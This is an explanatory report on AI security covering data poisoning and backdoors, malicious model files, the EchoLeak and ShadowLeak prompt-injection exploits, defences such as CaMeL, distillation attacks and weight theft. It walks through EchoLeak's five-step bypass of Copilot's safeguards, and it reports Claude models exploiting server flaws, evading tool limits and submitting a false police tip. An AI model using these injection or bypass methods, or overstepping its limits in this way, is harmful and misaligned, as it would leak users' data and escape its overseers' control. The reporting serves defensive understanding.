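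*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) qualifies the idea that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant however much clean data there is. The researchers trained models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the behaviour remained common even when they were mixed with 400,000 clean ones. With 500, adding clean examples weakened it, and 400 among 100,000 were too few. None of these studies poisoned the pre-training of a model as large as today's leading ones, so nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough to poison one.

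### How planted text reaches a training set

Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) pointed out that many of the domain names in these lists had since expired. An attacker could buy one and put different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of a large image dataset.

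They also showed how to plant text through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train models on periodic copies of the encyclopedia. The copying program went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out to the minute when it would copy a given article and edit the article just before. The false text would stay in the copy even after volunteers corrected the live page.

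Graf and colleagues examined a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They did not post on real sites, and instead simulated comments on stored pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They multiplied three estimates:

- 3.4% of pages had comments.
- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text.
- 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for length, language and quality.

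An estimated 0.13% of poisoned pages would get into the training set, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250. That is feasible with automated posting. The estimate depends on one developer's published filters and on websites not blocking the posts.

Propagandists may already be reaching training data this way. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, found about 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in the web archive Common Crawl, up from 37 a year earlier. Their presence in the archive does not mean that a developer used them. DFRLab got a Meta model to reproduce an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

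### Poisoned packages and model files

Attackers can also offer developers code or models that are already harmful. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public repositories. AI developers download models similarly, often from Hugging Face. A downloaded model includes weights and usually some code to run them, and Microsoft (2026) stresses that attackers can tamper with either. Tampered weights may contain a backdoor like those described above, while tampered code is ordinary malware that can take over a computer as soon as someone loads the model.

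In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer (2026) reported, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, that an account called Open-OSS had published an imitation on Hugging Face. The imitation copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a program that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows computers. Its page was among the most popular on the site and showed more than 200,000 downloads, though HiddenLayer at first called the number "likely artificially inflated". The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled access to the page.

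Pickle, an older format for storing models, can contain instructions that a computer runs when it opens the file. In March 2026 someone used it to disguise malware as a copy of the Chinese model Qwen2. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the file gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and people downloaded it 108 times in three days. None of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Formats that store only numbers prevent this attack, but they don't protect against backdoors in the numbers.

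### How well the defences work

Filters can remove suspicious text before training, but they catch random gibberish more easily than fluent false statements. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the training data, a step some developers use to improve quality, the rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter also has to catch nearly all of them.

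Provenance records show where data came from and whether it has changed. A dataset's publisher can list a hash of each picture, so that developers can reject any picture that someone later replaces. This stops the expired-domain attack, but not an attacker who planted material before the publisher made the list. For Wikipedia, copying the articles in random order, or waiting for volunteers to correct recent edits, makes it much harder for an attacker to time an edit so that it ends up in the copy.

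Developers can also favor sources they trust. Hu and colleagues suggest giving anonymous web text less weight, and Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately. These measures would reduce the influence of attackers, but they would also reduce the influence of people who write on small forums or need anonymity. Speakers of less common languages face a particular problem, because attackers can more easily dominate the small amount of text available in those languages.

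Other defenders search a finished model for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so Microsoft's scanner prompts the model to output memorised text, then tests fragments of it to see which ones draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. Part of a trigger often works as well as the whole, which makes the search easier. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective and seldom flagged clean models.

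The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its sampling method to a backdoor that responded to a topic, Harry Potter, and only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with it. Other scanners show different weaknesses:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights of two small models in 14 of 14 ordinary cases, but in none of 16 when the attacker knew the method and worked around it.
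- *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified four of five backdoored models, but also rated all 17 clean ones "suspicious".

All three scanners need access to the model's weights, so independent researchers can check an open-weight model, while users of a hosted model have to trust its provider. But anyone can also alter an open-weight model and publish the result.

Standard tests of ability are little help in detecting poisoning, since the poisoned models in *PoisonForge* scored within one percentage point of the originals. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before the computer carries them out, for example by asking the user to confirm a risky command. This could stop a harmful download whatever the trigger, but it would not catch a planted opinion about vaccines or aircraft.

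### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, but the article does not name specific techniques. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model, for example, could find this requirement hard to meet because it may never have seen the model's training data.

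For systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, the duty was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The duty applies from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

### Artists who poison their own pictures

Some artists use poisoning to defend their work. Nightshade, a free program that Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, makes small changes to a picture before the artist puts it online. People still see a dog, for example, but to an image-generating model the picture closely resembles a cat. A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. In the group's tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one concept in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. So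 few are enough because even a dataset of billions of pictures contains relatively few of any one thing.

Zhao's group says it wants to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that companies pay artists instead. Supporters add that website owners can ask companies not to collect their pictures, but companies can ignore the request. Nightshade does not harm developers who get permission for every picture.

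Critics reply that poisoned pictures can damage the model of a university that downloaded a public dataset in good faith, as well as that of a company that ignored an artist's wishes. The users of a damaged model have done nothing to the artist either. The protection also may not last. In 2025, researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, a program that detects pictures treated with Nightshade and removes the changes. An artist cannot update a picture that a company has already copied, so the company can keep it and wait for better removal tools.

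## An email that made Microsoft's assistant leak data

Prompt injection, unlike the planting of training data, works on a finished model. The attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. In June 2025 the company Aim Security published a serious example, which it named EchoLeak. A stranger could send one email to an employee of a company that used Microsoft 365 Copilot and obtain confidential information from the company's files. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, so security researchers call the attack "zero-click".

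Public vulnerability catalogues list EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Under both ratings, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the internet without an account.

### How the email reached the model and the data got out

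Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Its model learned nothing about any particular customer's business during training, so when an employee asks a question, a search program finds emails and files that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot can search whatever the employee is allowed to read, so it can answer a question such as when the budget meeting is, even if the answer is in an email the employee has forgotten.

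The same mailbox held email from outsiders, and the search program could select a message that nobody had opened. An attacker therefore needed only an employee's address and a reasonable guess at what the employee would ask about.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from published accounts. It got past Microsoft's safeguards as follows:

1. The attacker sends the email. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, but the attacker worded these as a business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let them through.
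2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. The search program puts the email into the prompt next to internal documents, and no safeguard keeps the outsider's text apart from the rest. The model follows the email's instructions, which are to pick out the most sensitive details and add them to the end of a web address belonging to the attacker. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it.
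3. Copilot includes the address in its answer as a link. A filter was supposed to remove links to outside websites, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them. The attacker used another standard notation, in which the address stands on a separate line below the text. So far, the data would leave only if the employee clicked the link.
4. The attacker removes the need for a click by having Copilot present the address as a picture. Programs that display web content load pictures automatically, and requesting one sends its full address, including the stolen details, to the server that hosts it. Here another safeguard worked at first. Copilot's display could load pictures only from a list of approved sites, and the attacker's was not among them.
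5. The attacker sends the request through an approved site. A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address passed to it, so Copilot's display contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

To the employee, the attack looked like a picture that had failed to load. Aim calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation," meaning that text from someone outside the company led the large language model (LLM) to use information that person had no right to see.

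### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May. Both published their accounts on 11 June. Copilot runs on Microsoft's computers, so customers had nothing to install and there was no patch gap. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded pictures and this kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside email out of Copilot's answers in some situations. These changes limit what the model reads and how data can leave, but the model still can't reliably tell an instruction from a document.

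Microsoft, which runs the service and was in the best position to look, said it had found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers. Outsiders cannot check this claim. As far as anyone knows, only the researchers who reported the attack carried it out.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports Aim's claim that this was the first zero-click vulnerability found in an AI system. However, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, including Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, though the victim still had to click the link.

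A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources and writes a report. If a user had connected it to Gmail, hidden instructions in an email could make it find private information in the inbox and send it to an attacker by visiting a web address that contained the information. The agent made the request from OpenAI's computers, so an employer watching its own network might have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after researchers reported it, and there is no public record of victims.

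### Why the fix for databases does not work here

Microsoft's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, calls EchoLeak "AI command injection". The name recalls SQL injection, an attack that programmers can prevent completely in a given query by first sending the database the command with a gap for the visitor's text. The database interprets the command before it receives the text, so the text can only fill the gap. If someone searches a library catalogue for a book called "Delete all members", the database looks for that title and doesn't delete any members.

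A language model processes instructions and data together, so any token in the prompt, including those in a retrieved email, can influence the answer. Developers can train the model to treat marked text only as data, which makes it less likely to follow instructions in that text but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

Checking the text beforehand is also harder. A date field on a form can reject anything that is not a date, but a legitimate email can contain any sentence. "Please put together the latest figures for the project" is an ordinary request between colleagues. It becomes part of an attack when a stranger writes it and Copilot carries it out, and a filter that checks only the wording cannot distinguish the attack from the ordinary request.

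### The confused deputy and the three conditions for theft

Computer scientists call part of this problem the "confused deputy", after a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. He described a compiler, a program that translates code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held the customers' bills. One user told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

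Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Copilot was in the same position, because the sender of the email could not open any internal documents but Copilot could open every one available to the employee. Hardy's solution was to attach permission to each request, so that a program asked to write a file would use the requester's permission rather than its own. That is difficult with a language model, which doesn't reliably keep track of who asked for what.

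Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) offers a simpler test. An attacker may be able to steal data from an agent that combines:

- access to private data,
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control, and
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

Copilot could read internal files, received email from strangers, and loaded pictures in its display. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents this kind of theft. Amazon, for example, dealt with a similar flaw in its business assistant by no longer displaying links.

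The test is easy to apply but hard to satisfy, because people want agents for these combinations. An assistant that arranges meetings has to read a private calendar, accept messages from other people and send replies. Developers can also overlook a way for data to leave, such as a picture, because it does not look like a means of communication. The test covers only theft, and an agent without private data can still delete files or give a false answer because of something it read.

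### How well the defences work

Researchers usually test a defence by measuring how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete. The second measure is needed because an agent that refused to read email would avoid malicious email but couldn't work as a mail assistant. AgentDojo, a widely used test that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024, has 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and office-chat programs, with hostile instructions planted in the material the agent has to read.

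Low success rates can be misleading, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, but how well this works depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In its February 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported tests with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts. The attacker never succeeded when Claude was writing code. When Claude operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the attacker eventually succeeded in about 79% of scenarios, or 57% with extra safeguards. Anthropic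 has since released newer models. Training a model to ignore such instructions can also make it less useful when the user wants it to follow a document, such as a printer's installation guide.

Filters check text before the model reads it, as Microsoft's classifier did. In the original AgentDojo tests, adding a filter to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about 58% to 8%. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69% to 41%, because the filter wrongly flagged harmless text and stopped the agent. Researchers have since defeated many published filters by adapting their attacks to the filter they are testing.

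Asking the user to confirm risky actions works only if the user pays attention. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant should ask before it contacts an unknown website, which would have given the employee a chance to stop EchoLeak. But an employee who sees such questions all day may approve them without reading them. Anthropic found in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, but such a high rate suggests that people seldom investigate.

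Anthropic responded with "auto mode", which interrupts users less often by relying on a second model to decide whether an action is safe enough to go ahead without asking them. In Anthropic's tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. According to Willison, auto mode is now the default on most paid plans for individuals and small teams.

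The remaining approach accepts that the model may be fooled and limits what can happen as a result. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to find the plumber's address in an email and send the plumber the floor plan:

1. One model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: find the plumber's email, take the address from it, and send the floor plan there.
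2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything, whatever the email tells it to do.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and labels each piece of information with its source and with the people allowed to see it.
4. Before each action, the program checks these labels against fixed rules. One rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email unless the user agrees.

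An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, such as forwarding the user's bank statements, because the plan is made before the second model reads the email. The instruction could still make the second model return the wrong address, but the label would show that the address came from outside, and the rule would block the file or prompt a question. This resembles Hardy's solution because permission depends on where each request and each piece of data came from.

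With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with a guarantee that the rules held, while an agent without protection completed 84%. This loss is much smaller than the one the filter caused, although the two tests used different models. The guarantee is only as good as the rules, which someone has to write for every tool. CaMeL also has trouble with requests such as "do what Anna asks in this email", where the plan depends on text that the first model must not see. Nor can it prevent false content, so if a stranger's email gives a false price, a summary of the email may repeat it.

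Designers also have to account for every way data can leave the system. In EchoLeak, data left when the program displaying the model's answer loaded a picture, without the model using any tool to send it. Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict list of sites from which the program may load pictures would have stopped the final leak, but that separating trusted from untrusted text alone would not have. They inferred this from the published stages of the attack and did not test it. Microsoft already had a list of allowed sites, but it included a service that would fetch anything.

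Developers increasingly treat indirect prompt injection as a permanent problem. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's AI security team that it is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

### Injections on ordinary web pages

Agents that browse the web read text from far more people than agents that read only a company's mailbox. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, point out that a web page's owner, its contributors and outside attackers can all put instructions on it. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for such instructions in Common Crawl, a web archive whose monthly copies each contain 2 to 3 billion pages.

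Google first searched for typical phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless articles and research papers about prompt injection. Google's model Gemini then judged whether each passage fitted the page around it, and people checked the results. A filter in an assistant would also have difficulty telling attacks from writing about them, and might refuse to summarise an article on how to protect against prompt injection.

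Many of the remaining injections were not attacks on the reader. Some were pranks that told AI systems to change their tone. Some website owners wanted AI systems to include certain facts in any summary, and others wanted their business recommended over competitors. One page tried to deter AI agents by luring them to another page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were crude. A few pages told AI systems to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

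The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the totals, so the increase may represent only a small number of pages. The search left out most social media and all private email, the route EchoLeak used, and it could miss unusual wording. Google still expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents can now do more for an attacker who controls them and attackers are using agents to automate their work.

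### Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody has tried to deceive it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In some cases Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, or obtained data that required a fee or an access token. In others it submitted sensitive forms, or used link-shortening services to get around limits on the tool it used to open web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

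*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most cases came to light in a review of test records that began in July. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

Unlike in the other cases, Claude did not have to work around a restriction in the most widely reported one. On 18 July an automated test told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a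 False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The department learned of the tip more than eleven weeks later, on 7 October, when Anthropic got in touch. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

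Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world effects. It notified the agencies concerned, briefed the White House and began changing Claude's training. It also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case in the report, though Anthropic already knew about these cases. Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found or how many records it had searched, so outsiders cannot work out how often Claude does this. It kept most of the affected organisations anonymous, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

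Most defences against prompt injection would not have helped here. A filter would have found no hostile text on the police page, and CaMeL's labels limit what strangers can make an agent do, but Claude was pursuing its own user's task. Restrictions on an agent's actions work whether or not there is an injection. If the test had blocked Claude from submitting any form on a real website, the false tip could not have reached the police.

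### Assistants that can see the whole screen

End-to-end encrypted messages still have to appear in readable form on the recipient's screen, where an assistant with access to everything on the device can read them. The best-known dispute about this concerns Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and uses AI to make the pictures searchable, so a user can find things like a recipe seen last week without remembering where it was.

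Security researchers soon found that an early version of Recall kept the text from these pictures in a database that malicious software on the computer could easily read. Microsoft postponed the release and changed the design. Recall is now off unless the user turns it on. It encrypts the pictures, and the user has to sign in again to see them. Users can exclude particular programs and websites, and a filter tries to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft says the pictures stay on the computer and that it cannot see them. The revised version reached users in April 2025.

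These changes did not satisfy Signal, the encrypted messaging app. In May 2025 Signal set its Windows program to block screenshots of its window by default, using a function designed to stop people from copying films. Signal complained that Microsoft had given app developers no proper way to keep their content out of Recall. Blocking screenshots can interfere with screen readers, which many blind people depend on, so Signal lets users turn the setting off.

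Signal objects partly because a conversation involves more than one person. Someone who sends a message set to disappear after an hour cannot know whether the recipient's computer has saved a picture of it. Microsoft's consent requirement protects the computer's owner but gives the sender no choice. Anyone who can sign in as the owner, such as a partner who knows the PIN, might be able to search months of other people's messages.

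Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, has argued that an agent asked to find a concert, book tickets and tell the user's friends would need access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messaging app. Such an agent meets all three of Willison's conditions, so a hostile web page might be able to make it leak private messages without anyone breaking the encryption. If the model runs on a provider's computers, the agent also has to send the messages there, and the provider may keep them.

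Supporters of Recall can reply that recipients have always been able to save a message or photograph the screen, and that people should be free to keep a searchable record of what they do on their own computers. Some people with memory problems may benefit greatly from one. Recall also reports nothing to the authorities, unlike the scanners proposed in the EU. But a person has to decide to photograph a message, while Recall saves whatever is on the screen. Microsoft could meet part of Signal's objection by letting any app exclude its own window from Recall without disabling screen readers. Users would lose some searchable history, but the people who write to them would not have to rely on each recipient's settings.

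## Copying a model through its own answers

Every answer from a hosted model contains some information about how the model behaves. A competitor that collects enough answers can train its own model to behave similarly, without breaking into the provider's computers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

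### Recovering a small model exactly

If a model is simple enough, an attacker can calculate all of its weights from a few answers. A logistic model, a type often used in credit scoring, turns d inputs into a probability p:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds. An attacker does not know the d weights or the constant b, d + 1 unknowns in total. If the service returns exact probabilities, each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

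Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that a customer will fail to repay, using the number of missed payments and the number of other loans. Here d = 2, so the attacker invents three customers:

| Missed payments | Other loans | Model's answer | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first answer gives b = ln(1/4), or about −1.39. One missed payment multiplies the odds by 4, so w₁ = ln 4, about 1.39. One other loan doubles them, so w₂ = ln 2, about 0.69. The attacker now has the whole model. For a customer with one missed payment and one other loan, the copy and the bank's model both give odds of 1/4 × 4 × 2 = 2, a probability of two in three.

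The three customers have to differ in the right way, because customers with none, one and two of both things would reveal only the sum of w₁ and w₂, not each value separately. The bank can also return rounded probabilities, or just "accept" or "refuse". An attacker who sees only decisions needs many more queries, and can find the boundary between accepted and refused customers but not the probabilities behind the decisions.

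### Training a student on a teacher's answers

A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, and its provider usually returns words rather than exact probabilities, so competitors use distillation instead of trying to calculate the weights. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher.

If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn from them directly. When the teacher gives "years" an 80% chance of being the next word and "days" 20%, the training program adjusts the student towards the same figures. With a hosted model, the distiller usually has to collect prompts and written answers instead. The training program then lowers the student's perplexity on the teacher's answers, which is a measure of how improbable they are under the student's own predictions. This makes the student more likely to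 write similar answers.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the US national security think tank CNAS, describes other ways to use a teacher model. The teacher can create practice problems, remove errors from training data, or write out its reasoning step by step so that the student can imitate the method as well as the result. It can also grade the student's attempts. A weak model can check a sum, but it takes a capable one to judge whether a student has correctly translated a large program into another programming language.

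A student model improves most at the kinds of task in its training data, but some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), based on its own experiments, that distillation can improve a model's dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the collected answers are about those subjects.

The teacher's safeguards generally don't carry over to the student, as Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*, on behalf of an association of leading AI developers. Training on examples of refusals could teach the student to refuse dangerous requests, but a distiller has little reason to include them. The provider's filters are separate programs, so training on the teacher's answers doesn't copy them.

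### The evidence against the three companies

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The three companies reached it through proxy services, which resell access from large numbers of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic did not say how many accounts each company used, except that Moonshot had "hundreds". It did count exchanges, meaning a prompt and its answer, and in September it published further counts:

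| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

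In February Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies with "high confidence", using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

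DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers and to write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer users away from such topics.

The links to named staff are stronger evidence than the match with MiniMax's plans, because many companies update their products at similar times. But Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check it. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

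It is also unclear how much the companies gained. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with roughly 6.4 billion in the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 model. But DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges, or 1.5 to 4 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length.

To measure the gain directly, analysts would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but CNAS notes that they have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do especially well on programming tests, which could result from distillation or from the companies' own priorities.

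### What OpenAI, Google and governments have done

OpenAI had also been complaining about distillation of its models since early 2025. Google reported in February 2026 that someone had sent over 100,000 prompts to extract its model's reasoning, but did not name a culprit. In April, a White House memorandum accused foreign entities, "principally based in China", of industrial-scale distillation.

The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with results close to those of the best US models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing US technology, including from Claude Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days since Fable's release on 1 July (Shen, 2026). However, WinBuzzer (2026) was reporting on the public version of Fable 5 on 11 June, about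 five weeks before K3 came out, and fine-tuning on another model's answers takes much less time than training a model from scratch.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and a double standard, in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry added that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), named six companies in a joint advisory on distillation. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

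In its September report, Anthropic added the accusation that some companies had passed on their own customers' data. Moonshot, for example, reportedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic found passwords and internal company documents in such requests. Customers who had chosen a Chinese provider had no way of knowing that a US company could read what they typed. Anthropic also described in the report what some of these customers were working on. One was analysing surveillance video of a single individual.

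The US government has so far publicised distillation more than it has punished it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April, but in mid-November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had not responded to the accusations by adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee recommended penalising "illicit extraction".

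### Stealing the weights themselves

Distilling a model produces an imitation, and requires computing power and a reasonably good model to start from. A thief who copies the weights has the original model, and is as free of the provider's control as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The thief can also study the model to find inputs that fool it, or distil it in private using its exact output probabilities.

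*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that a company should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Skilled individuals or small groups looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal organisations, and insiders such as dishonest employees.
4. The ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations.

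RAND's recommendations include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people use them, screening for insider threats, and encrypting the weights even while the model runs. For the fifth and highest level, companies would also need isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. Because weights are large, these limits give a company time to notice that they are being copied. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection that carries one megabyte per second takes more than 11 days. RAND judged that no company could reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies.

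The leading companies publish their security goals, but outsiders have few ways to check whether the companies meet them. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's security levels to set goals for models with dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic limited the flow of data out of the systems holding its weights and began requiring two people to approve access. These measures were meant to stop most thieves, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target Anthropic specifically. After Anthropic reported the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model in 2026, a US think tank asked the White House for stronger protection of weights, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*.

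Better protection of the weights does nothing against distillation, because a distiller only needs answers.

### The defences and what they cost honest users

A rate limit, which caps how many requests an account can make, works poorly against someone with thousands of accounts. If Anthropic had allowed each account 100 exchanges per day, 24,000 accounts could still have collected 16 million exchanges in a week. A limit low enough to stop this would also stop researchers who put thousands of test questions to a model from a single account.

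Providers can look for accounts that act together. A request for careful data analysis is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest distillation. To find the pattern, the provider has to examine and compare its customers' prompts. It may also mistakenly ban a research group whose members run the same test. Proxy services make the pattern harder to find by mixing in ordinary requests, and each company sees only its own part of the traffic. Amazon, for example, promises customers who use Claude through its cloud service that it won't share their prompts with the model's developer.

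CNAS proposes that companies share hashes of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves. This would reveal less about users, though a false match could get someone banned by several companies. Anthropic makes some suspicious users prove their identity.

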